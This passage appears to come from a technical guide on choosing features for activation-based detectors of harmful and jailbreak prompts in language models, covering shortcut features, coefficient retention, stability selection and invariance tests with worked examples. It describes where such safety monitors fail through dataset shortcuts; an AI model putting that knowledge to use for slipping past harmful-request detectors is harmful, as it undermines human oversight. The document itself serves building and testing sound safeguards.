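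This filter works well for a handful of prompts, which is mostly how Templeton and colleagues used it, but it is too strict for many. A unit that is active on 95% of harmful prompts has a 77% chance of being active on all of 5 prompts, but only a 0.6% chance of being active on all of 100. For larger sources, a developer can instead require a unit to be active on, say, at least 30% of the harmful prompts in every source and at most 2% of the benign ones. The choice of benign prompts determines which shortcuts the filter removes. Safe questions about killing a Python process, unlike school maths problems, would remove units that respond to the word "kill".

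Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, filter by how much the two classes overlap. They project the outputs of the model's components on its refusal direction, the direction from average harmless to average harmful activations, and estimate a smooth curve for each class. The overlap is the area under both curves:

overlap = ∫ min(p_harmful(x), p_benign(x)) dx

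Overlap ranges from 0 for fully separate curves to 1 for identical ones. The detector keeps the components with an overlap below 0.3, standardises each against benign prompts, and averages the largest values. For normal curves with equal variance, the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), so the cut-off of 0.3 corresponds to d ≈ 2.1.

This filter would keep F2 (overlap 0.21) and reject the other three features if it were applied to source 1 alone. Overlap also doesn't depend on the sign of d, so F2's d of −1 in source 3 gives the same overlap (0.62) as F1's d of 1 in source 1. A developer who uses overlap should therefore compute it in each source and check the sign of d separately.

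Yin and colleagues instead pooled several harmful datasets and took all the benign prompts from Alpaca. In Llama-3-8B, 1,055 components passed the filter. The model has only 1,024 attention heads, so the list must include other parts of the model. So many components should pass such a strict filter only if the two classes are very easy to tell apart. On a set of difficult benign prompts, the detector beat the other training-free methods they tested but still flagged about 58% of the prompts.

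The cut-off also makes the selection sensitive to how much the developer smooths the curves. In a related analysis of Llama-3-8B with a cut-off of 0.5, Yin and colleagues reduced the smoothing to a fifth of its usual level. The two groups of heads selected this way had Jaccard similarities of only 0.18 and 0.15 with the original groups, although the ranking of all heads by overlap hardly changed (rank correlation 0.93). When the smoothing was within 20% of its usual level, the similarities were at least 0.80.

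### Coefficient retention

The scores so far treat each feature alone. A probe uses many features together, and the weight it gives to one depends on the others. Fomin therefore proposes a measure based on the weights themselves, which he calls LODO coefficient retention. For feature j it is

r_j = min over i of (w_j without source i / w_j)

where w_j is the feature's weight when the probe trains on all sources. If that weight is 2.0, and it becomes 0.6, 2.1 and 1.9 as each of three sources is left out, then r_j = 0.6/2.0 = 0.3. A value near 1 means that no single source is responsible for the weight. A negative value means that the weight changes sign when one source is missing. The calculation takes little extra work because LODO already requires all these probes.

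Fomin excludes features whose weight is almost zero, since the ratio would be meaningless. He counts a remaining feature as a shortcut if r_j is below 0.5. He says he limits r_j to between 0 and 2, but reports negative values elsewhere. This inconsistency doesn't affect which features count as shortcuts, because zero and negative values are both below 0.5.

If each weight is the feature's mean d over the training sources, F1 has a retention of 0.95 and F3 has a retention of 1. Removing source 1 changes F2's mean from 0.5 to −0.5, so its retention is −1. It also lowers F4's mean from 0.97 to 0.55, so F4's retention is 0.57. F4 therefore passes at a cut-off of 0.5 but fails at 0.7.

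The cut-off matters just as much for real features. At the standard cut-off, Fomin found 14 shortcuts (28%) among the 50 SAE units with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B. The share was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. On Gemma-3-27B, it was 44% at the standard cut-off. On Llama, the share also rises with the number of units examined, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

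Retention is a minimum, so it also tends to fall as sources are added. The weights were stable overall across the 18 rounds on Llama. For the top 200 units, the standard deviation of a weight was on average 16% of its mean, and 179 units kept the same sign in every round. Many of these units still counted as shortcuts because one large drop is enough.

### Two kinds of shortcut

Fomin divides the shortcuts into two kinds. A pure dataset shortcut identifies a dataset directly, for example by its email formatting. A context-dependent shortcut is active across several datasets, but its relation to the label depends on which of them are in the training set. He tells them apart by the firing ratio, the share of malicious prompts on which the unit is active divided by the share of benign ones:

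| Top 50 units, Llama-3.1-8B | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Retention below 0.5 | 8 (pure shortcuts) | 6 (context-dependent shortcuts) |
| Retention 0.5 or more | 13 | 23 |

The six context-dependent shortcuts are more worrying because someone who checked only how often a unit fires on each class would have trusted them. One lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset, Jayavibhav, was left out.

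The division into pure shortcuts and context-dependent units is much less reliable than the total of 14. With a firing-ratio cut-off of 1.0, three are pure shortcuts and 11 are context-dependent, but raising the cut-off to 2.0 makes 13 of them pure shortcuts and leaves one context-dependent. The ratio is also a doubtful measure of separation, because a unit that is active five times as often on benign prompts as on harmful ones has a ratio of 0.2 and is put in the left-hand column, even though it separates the classes well.

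Eleven of the 14 shortcuts depended on three datasets that contain only malicious examples: six on Mosscap, three on LLMail and two on Yanismiraoui. This fits the earlier argument about single-class sources.

Fomin checked the classification against other measures. The stable units had a mean d of 0.48, compared with 0.31 for the shortcuts, and their firing rates on malicious prompts were more consistent between datasets. The difference in d is modest, so d on the pooled data alone wouldn't have identified the shortcuts. These checks are only indirect evidence, because nobody knows which units are truly shortcuts. Removing the 14 units also barely changed the probe's AUROC.

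### Where retention goes wrong

Retention can miss a shortcut that two sources share, because when one is left out, the other still keeps the weight high. Suppose there are 17 equal sources, and a formatting feature has d = 3 in two of them and 0 in the rest. If the weight is again the mean d, it is 6/17 ≈ 0.35 with all sources and 3/16 ≈ 0.19 when one of those two is left out. The retention is 0.53, so the feature passes. With three affected sources, the retention would be 0.71, which passes even the strictest cut-off that Fomin tried.

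His own data may contain a case of this. He merged Mosscap and Gandalf for the accuracy results because they share a system prompt, but he kept them separate in the shortcut analysis. Gandalf has only 114 prompts to Mosscap's 10,000, so it can't have hidden every Mosscap shortcut, and the analysis did find six. But Gandalf may have hidden a few others by keeping them above the cut-off.

A developer can fix this by leaving out related sources together and using the lowest ratio from those rounds as well. If they don't know which sources are related, they could leave out each pair in turn, which takes 136 probes for 17 sources.

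Correlated features cause the opposite error. Two SAE units might respond to nearly the same harmful content and each have a weight of 1.0. When one source is left out, small changes in the data might shift the weights to 0.4 and 1.6. The probe still gives the content the same total weight, but the first unit has a retention of 0.4 and counts as a shortcut. Fomin's probes penalise large weights, which tends to spread weight evenly between similar units. The problem would probably be worse with the type of penalty in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, which tends to select one feature from a group of similar ones.

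Retention can also lead to rejecting a good feature if only one source covers a type of harm. Mosscap and Gandalf are the only sources in the benchmark devoted to extracting passwords, so a unit that detects such attempts could lose most of its weight without Mosscap. Some of the six Mosscap "shortcuts" might be units of this kind.

The table of d by source helps with the last two problems. A feature will still have a high d in every source if weight only shifted between it and a similar one. A specialised feature will have a high d wherever its type of harm appears. If that harm appears in just one source, the developer needs another source before deciding whether to keep the feature.

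### Re-weighting explanations

Retention can also help explain why a probe flagged a prompt. The usual explanation lists the units with the largest contributions, z_j × w_j, where z_j is unit j's value on that prompt, but some of those units may be shortcuts. Fomin multiplies each contribution by the unit's retention:

adjusted contribution = z_j × w_j × r_j

In Fomin's role-play jailbreak about "energetic materials", the out-of-place "non-English/encoding" unit contributed 10.8 to the score, while a unit for jailbreaks that ask the model to act in two modes contributed 4.05. If their retentions were 0.2 and 0.9 (invented values, since Fomin doesn't list them), the adjusted contributions would be 2.2 and 3.6, and the more relevant unit would rank higher.

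Fomin compared the two methods on 1,000 prompts, and the top 20 units changed for 98.1% of them. Units that dropped out had a mean retention of 0.27, while their replacements averaged 0.99. But multiplying by retention necessarily favours high-retention units, so these numbers don't show that the new explanations are better. Fomin leaves human evaluation to future work.

The adjusted explanation can also mislead a reviewer, because the adjustment doesn't change the probe. If the formatting unit caused the probe to flag a harmless email, the adjusted list may hide that unit. A reviewer investigating an error should therefore see the original contributions next to the adjusted ones.

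## Checking that the selection survives resampling

If a developer collects new prompts from the same sources and scores the features again, the top-ranked features will usually change. Stability selection repeats the selection on random halves of the data and keeps only the features chosen nearly every time. This removes most features that ranked highly by luck, but not the shortcuts, which can be among the most stable features.

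### Why the ranking changes

A developer might have one source with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, and keep the 64 features with the largest absolute d out of 4,096. On a random half of the prompts, the d of a useless feature has a standard error of 0.2. If nearly all the features are useless, the 64th will have an absolute d of about 0.48. On average, a feature with a true d of 1 exceeds that cutoff in about 99% of halves, but one with a true d of 0.4 does so in only about a third, so resampling mostly changes the bottom of the list.

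*Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) describes this instability as a drawback of many selection methods. Correlated features make it worse, but how they do so depends on the method. If the developer ranks features one at a time, correlated features have similar errors, so a whole group tends to enter or leave the list together. A probe whose penalty sets most weights to zero needs only one member of the group, and changing a few prompts can change which one it uses. Barnard points out that swapping near-equivalent features reduces accuracy very little.

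### Stability selection step by step

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without replacement.
2. Run the whole selection on that half and keep the best q features.
3. Repeat this on about 100 halves and record each feature's selection frequency, the share of halves in which it made the list.
4. Keep the features whose frequency is at least π, a threshold usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

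Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, draw the halves in pairs, with no data shared between the two halves of a pair, and recommend 50 pairs. They also keep the class proportions the same in every half, which a developer should do with harmful and benign prompts. Inside a LODO round, the procedure should use only the training sources.

Repeating the selection takes little compute because the language model processes each prompt only once. For the penalised regressions that Meinshausen and Bühlmann studied, 100 half-size runs take about 25 times as much compute as one full run, or three times as much as ten-fold cross-validation.

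One of their experiments had almost as many candidates as a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They took 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes in each, and shuffled the values of all but six genes between samples, so that only those six could predict vitamin production. A penalised regression tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were unshuffled. When they also varied the penalty on each gene at random, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

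### How many false selections to expect

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved a limit on the expected number of useless features that pass:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where p is the number of candidates and π is above 0.5. With p = 4,096, q = 64 and π = 0.9, the limit is 4,096/(0.8 × 4,096) = 1.25.

The argument is short if the halves come in pairs with no prompts in common. A useless feature makes the list in one half with a probability of at most q/p = 1/64, so it makes both lists in a pair with a probability of at most 1/4,096. To reach a frequency of 0.9 over 50 pairs, it can be missing from at most 10 of the 100 lists, so it must be on both lists in at least 80% of the pairs. The probability of that is at most 1/(0.8 × 4,096). Summed over 4,096 features, this means the expected number of useless features that reach 0.9 is at most 1.25.

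These are the limits for other settings with 4,096 candidates:

| Features kept per half (q) | π = 0.6 | π = 0.75 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 128 | 20 | 8 | 5 |

A small q lowers the limit on false selections, but it can exclude good features. If 100 features are equally useful and q is 64, each is selected in at most 64% of resamples on average, so few or none will reach a selection frequency of 0.9. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) therefore recommends a q large enough to hold all the useful features. Accepting five false selections may be reasonable if about 100 good features are selected with them.

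The limit is too loose to be useful when q is very large. For example, Barnard's software counts a feature as selected in a resample if its importance is above the median, and keeps features selected in at least 70% of resamples. q is then half of p, so the limit for 4,096 features would be 2,560. Barnard chose this rule because it works with many kinds of model, and she doesn't claim that the limit applies to it.

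The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- the prompts are independent draws from one distribution;
- the useless features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them wouldn't change the pattern of selections, so they all have the same chance of making the list;
- the selection is no worse than random guessing at finding useful features.

Real activations are unlikely to meet the second assumption. A unit that never fires on these prompts can't be selected, so p should count only the units that do fire. If only 2,000 of an SAE's 131,072 units ever fire, the limit at q = 64 and π = 0.9 is 2.6, compared with 0.04 if p counts every unit.

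Shah and Samworth removed the second and third assumptions by redefining a mistake as a feature that passes even though a single half would rarely select it. For q = 64, "rarely" can mean a probability of 1/64 or less. With π = 0.9, the expected number of these rarely selected features that pass is at most 2% of the expected number that one half would select. The result is more general, but it doesn't protect against a feature that the underlying method selects often for a bad reason.

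The original limit can also be too cautious. Shah and Samworth used 1,908 genes and 62 samples to classify colon tissue as cancerous or normal. When they allowed an expected 0.1 mistakes and set q to 8, they selected only 0.5 genes on average under the original limit, and the classification error was about 28%, compared with 33% for always guessing "cancer". A sharper limit, which assumes that the selection frequencies follow a smooth curve of a certain kind, let them select 2.3 genes and reduced the error to about 17%.

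### Requiring the same sign

The developer should also record the sign of d in each half, and count a selection only when the sign matches the feature's usual one. Within one source, this check rarely matters for features that are selected often, because a d large enough for selection seldom changes sign. It matters more when the developer selects by probe weight, because the probe can shift weight between correlated features, which can change the sign of their weights.

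The rule also lowers the number of false selections. If a useless feature is equally likely to be selected with either sign, the developer in effect has 8,192 candidates instead of 4,096, and the limit on false selections falls from 1.25 to 0.63.

### Measuring agreement between lists

Two indices summarise how well the lists from different resamples agree. For two lists of k features out of p that have r in common, the Kuncheva index, which Ludmila Kuncheva proposed in 2007, is

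K = (r − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

Two random lists of k features drawn from p would share k²/p features on average. K corrects for this overlap, so it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical lists. Suppose two lists of 64 features from 4,096 share 32. Random lists would share one on average, so K = (32 − 1)/(64 − 1) = 0.49. The Jaccard overlap is 32/96 = 0.33.

Jaccard overlap doesn't correct for chance, which matters for long lists. Two random lists of 1,024 features would share about 256, giving a Jaccard of 0.14 and a Kuncheva index of 0.

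The Nogueira index, from work by Sarah Nogueira and colleagues, also handles lists of different lengths, which a penalised probe usually produces. For M lists with an average length of k̄, and with f_j as the selection frequency of feature j, it is

N = 1 − [(1/p) Σ_j (M/(M − 1)) f_j(1 − f_j)] / [(k̄/p)(1 − k̄/p)]

The numerator measures how much the selections vary from list to list, and the denominator measures how much they would vary if the lists were random. When all the lists have the same length, N equals the average Kuncheva index over all pairs, so it is also 0.49 in the example.

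The developer should compute these indices on halves with no prompts in common, because two halves drawn independently share about half of their prompts, which raises the agreement. The agreement between halves also gives a baseline for comparing sources. If two halves of one source agree at 0.8 and samples of the same size from two different sources agree at 0.2, noise can't explain most of the difference. Without that baseline, a low overlap like the 0.28 between two reasoning benchmarks in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought* is hard to interpret.

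### A stable feature can still be a shortcut

The four features from the scoring example show what happens when the developer runs stability selection in each source separately. Treat the d values given there as the true ones, with 100 prompts per class and a list of 64. These are the expected selection frequencies:

| Feature | d in sources 1, 2 and 3 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
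| F1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 99% | 98% | over 99% |
| F2 (phrasing) | 2.5, 0, −1.0 | over 99% | 2% | 99%, negative |
| F3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| F4 | 1.8, 0.6, 0.5 | over 99% | 72% | 53% |

The phrasing feature is selected in nearly every half of source 1, because its d is more than seven standard errors above the cut-off. It is also stable in source 3, where its d has the wrong sign, so the developer has to compare signs between sources as well as within them. F3 has the same d in every source but fails the resampling check in all of them, only because the sources are small. With about 350 prompts per class, its selection frequency would reach 90%.

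Collecting more prompts makes the shortcuts more stable too, because the ranking settles down whatever the features at the top are measuring.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, make the more hopeful assumption that some spurious features are sensitive to small changes in the input, so training against such changes will remove them. They report a 4.4% gain in robustness under changed conditions on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading cue. The assumption is reasonable for weak or accidental cues, but a cue as strong as the final punctuation that distinguished AdvBench from Alpaca will probably survive small changes to the activations.

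### Resampling prompts or sources

A developer with several sources can resample in three ways. The simplest is to draw prompts from the pooled data, but nearly every half then contains every source in about its usual proportion, so a feature that relies on a shortcut in a large source will look stable.

The developer can instead draw half of the prompts from each source, recompute d for each source, and combine the values with the rule they intend to use. This shows how much noise affects the combined score, but it doesn't test whether the score depends on particular sources, because every source is present each time.

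Drawing whole sources does test that. Take the formatting feature from the retention example, with d = 3 in a few of 17 equal sources and 0 in the rest. Suppose each source has 1,000 prompts per class and the developer keeps every feature with a mean d above 0.1. Resampling prompts would select it nearly every time. These are the results from drawing eight of the 17 sources at random, next to coefficient retention:

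| Sources with the shortcut | Frequency, resampling prompts | Frequency, resampling sources | Coefficient retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 47% | 0 |
| 2 | over 99% | 74% | 0.53 |
| 3 | over 99% | 88% | 0.71 |
| 4 | over 99% | 95% | 0.80 |

Resampling sources with a threshold of 0.9 rejects the shortcut when it affects up to three sources, but misses it when it affects four. Retention at its usual cut-off of 0.5 misses it when it affects two or more. Using the smallest d in each draw instead of the mean would reject the shortcut in every row, with the usual risk of losing features that detect only one type of harm.

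The limit on false selections doesn't carry over to this version. It would require sources drawn independently and at random from the population of sources the detector will be used on. Developers choose their sources, often from what is publicly available, and some are closely related. There are also few of them. Six sources give only 20 different sets of three, and those sets overlap heavily. The selection frequencies still help find features that depend on a few sources, but they don't give an error rate for a new source.

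### Harm directions from random splits

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) shows the difference between the two kinds of stability. Its detector fits a separate harm direction at each layer and tracks how far a prompt's last token lies along it from layer to layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted the directions on five random 80/20 splits of the data. Across four models and the five layers they list, the average cosine similarity between directions from different splits was 0.972 to 0.994, or angles of about 6° to 14°.

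Mohammad and Bayazıt describe the splits as independent, but two random 80% samples share about 80% of their prompts. For a direction fitted as a difference between class averages, that overlap would give a similarity of about 0.8 even if the labels were meaningless. Their fitting method also adjusts for the spread within each class, but a similar calculation gives a rough correction. If the sampling errors of two directions have a 0.8 correlation, similarities of 0.972 to 0.994 correspond to about 0.86 to 0.97 for training samples of the same size that share no prompts. That is still good agreement in a space with thousands of dimensions.

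But the splits only resample prompts. When Mohammad and Bayazıt changed the training source from WildGuardMix to Aegis, another safety dataset, results on HarmBench dropped:

| Model | F1 on HarmBench, trained on WildGuardMix | Trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 84.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.9 | 85.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 97.4 | 88.6 |

HarmBench was new to the detector in both cases, so the choice of training source made a difference of 9 to 13 points. Part of that could come from the threshold or the amount of training data. A more direct test would compare the cosine similarity between directions fitted on WildGuardMix and on Aegis with the similarity between directions fitted on disjoint halves of each dataset.

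### Grouping correlated features

Stability selection can reject good features because they are too similar to each other. If two SAE units carry the same information and a penalised probe picks one or the other at random, each is selected in about half of the resamples and both miss the cutoff. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest recording how often at least one member of a group is selected, which in this example would be every time. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) extends the method to groups of correlated features.

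The developer has to group the features before selecting any, without using the labels to judge which ones look useful. Features should share a group only if they are correlated within each class and in every training source. Otherwise, the developer might group a role-play feature with an explosives feature because both are common in one jailbreak collection.

The developer can then treat each group as one candidate, for instance by averaging its members. This reduces p, so the developer has to reduce q as well. With 1,000 groups and π = 0.9, keeping 64 groups per half would raise the limit on false selections from 1.25 to 5.1, while keeping 28 would bring it just under 1.

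An irrelevant feature can also be selected regularly because it correlates with several useful ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's random penalties reduce this problem, and *2D Stability Selection* (2026) addresses it by adding random noise to the features before each fit. Neither method would remove a shortcut that alone separates the classes.

For raw coordinates, selecting a direction may be better than selecting a list. In the earlier example, a difference of 3 standard deviations is spread evenly over 4,096 independent coordinates. All the coordinates are equally good, so chance determines which 64 rank highest, and lists from two disjoint samples would have a Kuncheva index of about 0. But with 10,000 prompts per class in each sample, the directions between the class averages would have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. A developer who looked only at the lists would wrongly conclude that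 there was no stable signal.

If the detector uses several directions, the developer can compare the subspaces they span. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one k-dimensional subspace, and the columns of V do the same for another, the overlap is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, divided by k. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/p for random ones in a p-dimensional space. For single directions, it equals the squared cosine similarity.

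### Use in harmful-request detectors

None of the harmful-request detectors discussed so far selects its features by stability selection, so their results don't show how much it would help. Fomin's coefficient retention is related, but it leaves out sources one at a time instead of resampling prompts.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, use a similar rule for a different purpose. They look for SAE units that change when a prompt is given an irrelevant sentence, a new format or a small edit. They select a unit if it changes in the same direction in most of the variants, for example in four out of five. On new variants of the same kinds, units chosen this way for Gemma 3 4B changed in the expected direction 87.6% of the time, compared with 81.6% for units chosen only by the size of the change. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 87.1% and 79.4%. Requiring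 a consistent direction across variants therefore helped, but the selected units still failed to change as expected about one time in eight.

Mei and Ma also measured how these units affected linear safety classifiers they had trained on the original prompts. On Gemma, the chosen units shifted the classifier's score by 0.240 on average, about 11 times as much as other units with similar weights. A developer could use the same procedure in reverse, to find units that respond strongly to formatting and check whether the detector works without them.

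## Testing whether a feature's separation is invariant

A feature can survive resampling and still relate to harmfulness differently in each source. Four tests can reveal such differences. They are good at catching clear differences, but with only a few sources they can't establish that the relationship stays the same.

### Two meanings of "invariant"

Either of two things may stay the same across sources:

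- **the feature given the label**: harmful prompts have the same distribution of feature values in every source, and so do benign prompts;
- **the label given the feature**: a prompt with a particular feature value is equally likely to be harmful in every source.

A change in the share of harmful prompts breaks the second but not the first. Take an SAE unit that is either active or inactive, and three sources:

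| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are harmful | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Unit active on harmful prompts | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Unit active on benign prompts | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Harmful share when the unit is active | 80% | 31% | 80% |
| Harmful share when it is inactive | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Sources A and B differ only in their share of harmful prompts, which statisticians call label shift. In source B, 100 out of 1,000 prompts are harmful. The unit activates on 80 of those and on 180 of the 900 benign prompts, so only 31% of the prompts that activate it (80 of 260) are harmful. The AUROC and the error rates are the same as in source A.

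Source C is the reverse case. A prompt that activates the unit has an 80% chance of being harmful, as in source A, but far fewer prompts activate it, and the AUROC drops.

A detector with one fixed threshold needs the distribution of the feature given the label to stay the same across data sources, because its error rates depend only on that distribution. The probability of the label given the feature matters when someone reads the score as a probability of harm. If only the share of harmful prompts changes (label shift), a well-fitted logistic regression changes only in its constant b. For example, if the share falls from 50% to 10%, b falls by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so a developer who knows the new share can correct for it.

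Which kind of invariance is more plausible depends on how the sources were built. If people set out to write harmful prompts, the label came first, so it is natural to compare the feature's distribution given the label. If annotators labelled existing traffic under one policy, the distribution of the label given the text is more likely to stay the same across sources. Two sources with different labelling policies may share neither distribution.

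Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, argue that requiring the label given the features to stay entirely the same is often too restrictive. They split it into a part that stays fixed and a part that the developer can estimate from unlabelled data in the new source. A much simpler version of this idea works for our SAE unit. If 26% of the prompts in source B activate it, the harmful share π must satisfy

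0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26

which gives π = 10% without a single label. In source C, where 10% of prompts activate the unit, the same equation gives −17%. An impossible answer like this shows that the feature given the label has changed.

The estimate is much less useful when harmful prompts are rare. If the unit were active on 21% of benign prompts instead of 20%, the estimate would be about 1.7 percentage points too high. If the true share is 0.1%, that error is about 17 times the share itself. Goddard and Xiang tested their method on simulated data and an optical laboratory device, not on prompts.

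### Comparing effect sizes with Cochran's Q

The simplest test compares a feature's d across sources. Its null hypothesis (the claim that a test tries to reject) is that the true d is the same in every source. Cochran's Q, which comes from the methods for combining medical studies, measures how far the values of d are from their weighted average:

Q = Σ wᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)², where wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ² and d̄ = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

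Here SEᵢ is the standard error of d in source i, so noisier sources count for less. This is the working for F1 and F4 from the four-feature table, with 100 prompts per class:

| Feature | Source | d | SE² | Weight | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (d̄ = 1.00) | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0225 | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| | 2 | 0.9 | 0.0220 | 45.4 | 0.4 |
| | 3 | 1.1 | 0.0230 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| F4 (d̄ = 0.89) | 1 | 1.8 | 0.0281 | 35.6 | 29.7 |
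| | 2 | 0.6 | 0.0209 | 47.8 | 3.9 |
| | 3 | 0.5 | 0.0206 | 48.5 | 7.3 |

Q is about 0.9 for F1 and 41 for F4. Under the null hypothesis, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of sources minus one. With three sources, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects the null hypothesis for F4 but not for F1. Q is about 214 for F2, the phrasing feature, and exactly 0 for F3.

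A related figure, I², estimates how much of the variation in d goes beyond sampling noise:

I² = max(0, (Q − degrees of freedom)/Q)

I² is 0% for F1 and (41 − 2)/41 ≈ 95% for F4. For any feature whose d really varies between sources, I² rises towards 100% as the sources get larger, so it doesn't measure how much d varies in absolute terms.

Q depends on sample size in the same way. With only 10 prompts per class, F4's three values of d would give a Q of about 4, and the test would miss a drop from 1.8 to 0.5. With 1,000 per class, F1's values would give a Q of about 9, and the test would reject a feature that developers would want.

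The test also covers only d, so it would miss the earlier case in which every value in one source was higher by 1. To catch this shift, a developer can run Q separately on the benign means and the harmful means. With 100 prompts per class and a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 1 between two benign means gives a Q of 50, which is above the critical value of 3.84 for two sources. For SAE units, the same formula works on s, the gap in activation rates between the classes.

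### Invariant causal prediction

Q takes one feature at a time, but a set of features may have a steady relation to the label even if its members don't. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to search for such sets. For each set S, the null hypothesis is that once we know the features in S, the source gives no further information about the label. This is the second meaning of invariance, the label given the features. The procedure has three steps:

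1. Test every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. Keep the sets that the test doesn't reject.
3. Output the features that appear in all of those sets.

For a yes-or-no label, the developer can test a set of features by fitting one logistic regression to the pooled data from all the sources. The developer then computes each prompt's residual, which is its label (1 or 0) minus its predicted probability of harm. If the null hypothesis is true, the residuals should average about 0 in every source.

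In our example, pooling sources A and B equally gives a predicted probability of 63% when the unit is active and 10% when it isn't. The average residual is +0.14 in source A and −0.14 in source B. With 200 prompts from each, that gap is more than seven standard errors, so the unit fails the test. Pooling A and C gives an average residual of 0 in both, so the unit passes, even though its AUROC is 0.80 in one source and 0.64 in the other.

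If a set S* is invariant and the test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time, the developer keeps S* with probability at least 95%. The output is the overlap of all the kept sets, so whenever S* is kept, the output contains only features in S*. In the causal version of the theory, S* is the set of direct causes of the label. Activations don't cause a prompt to be harmful, but Peters and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies to any invariant set, so a developer can use the method without the causal interpretation.

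The method has several problems for a harmful-request detector, starting with the amount of computation it needs. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but 4,096 features have about 10^1233, so a developer would first have to cut the list to about a dozen. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) notes that the number of subsets still doubles with each variable even if we restrict the search to the smallest set of variables that makes the others uninformative about the label.

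Correlated features can also leave the output empty. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017), Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen looked for causes of national fertility rates, using continents as the sources. They kept three sets of variables. One contained only the under-five mortality rate, and the other two contained the infant mortality rate along with other variables. The two mortality rates are close substitutes, but no single variable was in all three sets, so the output was empty.

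Heinze-Deml and colleagues recover some information by looking for "defining sets", the smallest groups that share at least one member with every kept set. The two mortality rates form a defining set, so at least one of them is probably a cause. A developer could treat near-duplicate SAE units the same way.

The output is the overlap of the kept sets, and it may not be invariant. If the kept sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the output is {1}, which the test rejected. A developer who wants to train a probe should therefore start from one of the kept sets, of which there may be many. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, under two conditions on the sources, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the label and none of its effects. The smallest invariant set is therefore unique, but larger sets that add features other than the label's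 effects also pass.

The most serious problem is the assumption that the source affects the label only through the features. Label shift and differences in labelling policy both violate it. A developer could resample every source to contain 50% harmful prompts. That fixes the comparison of A with B, but it breaks the comparison of A with C, because balancing C raises the harmful share among its active prompts from 80% to 92%. So the developer has to decide which kind of invariance they want before balancing. Balancing also can't help with single-class sources, such as most of Fomin's.

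The guarantee also depends on the test's error rate. Heinze-Deml and colleagues explain that no useful test of this null hypothesis has a reliable error rate without further assumptions. They also found it hard to reject the wrong sets when the label had more than two direct causes. In Patel's experiments, two natural test designs were badly miscalibrated, and the better one he chose still rejected true hypotheses too often.

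There is some evidence that the approach helps on new sources. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility had changed in its countries. Their intervals, which should have contained the true change at least 90% of the time, did so 95% of the time. Intervals from an ordinary random forest using every variable did so 71% of the time. But a baseline that used the average change on the other continents reached 88%, and the problem had only nine candidate variables.

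With thousands of features, scoring them for invariance is more practical than testing each one exactly. Exact tests are difficult with many features and limited data, so Malarkkan and colleagues use invariant causal prediction to give features a score that guides their search.

### Comparing directions with random splits

A developer who uses a direction instead of a list of features can fit it separately on two groups of prompts and measure the angle between the two directions. The angle is hard to interpret alone, because noise makes any two fitted directions differ. A random-split null, which repeats the measurement after assigning the prompts to two groups at random, shows how large an angle to expect from chance.

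*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applied this to instructions for household robots. Some unsafe instructions use alarming words ("ignite the curtain"), while others sound harmless ("place a metal fork in the microwave"). The paper trained one probe to separate 113 alarming-sounding unsafe instructions from 300 safe ones, and another to separate 187 harmless-sounding unsafe instructions from the same 300. On Qwen2.5-3B, the angle between the probes' weights was 76.3°.

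Although 76.3° is close to a right angle, it does not by itself show that the model represents two unrelated kinds of danger, because random groups also produce large angles. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the 300 unsafe instructions into random groups of 113 and 187 and retrained the probes, the average angle was 60.4°. Over 200 shuffles, the standard deviation was 1.6° and no angle reached 76.3°.

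The observed angle is about ten standard deviations above the average from random shuffles, so we can clearly reject the null hypothesis that the two groups are interchangeable. The paper reports p < 0.0001, which assumes that the random angles follow a normal distribution, because 200 shuffles alone can't establish a p-value below about 0.005.

The test doesn't show why the groups differ. Wang and colleagues sorted the unsafe instructions with a list of 25 keywords, so the groups differ in vocabulary by construction. "Break", for example, appears in 34 unsafe instructions of the first kind and in one safe instruction. Some of the extra 16° may come from words like these.

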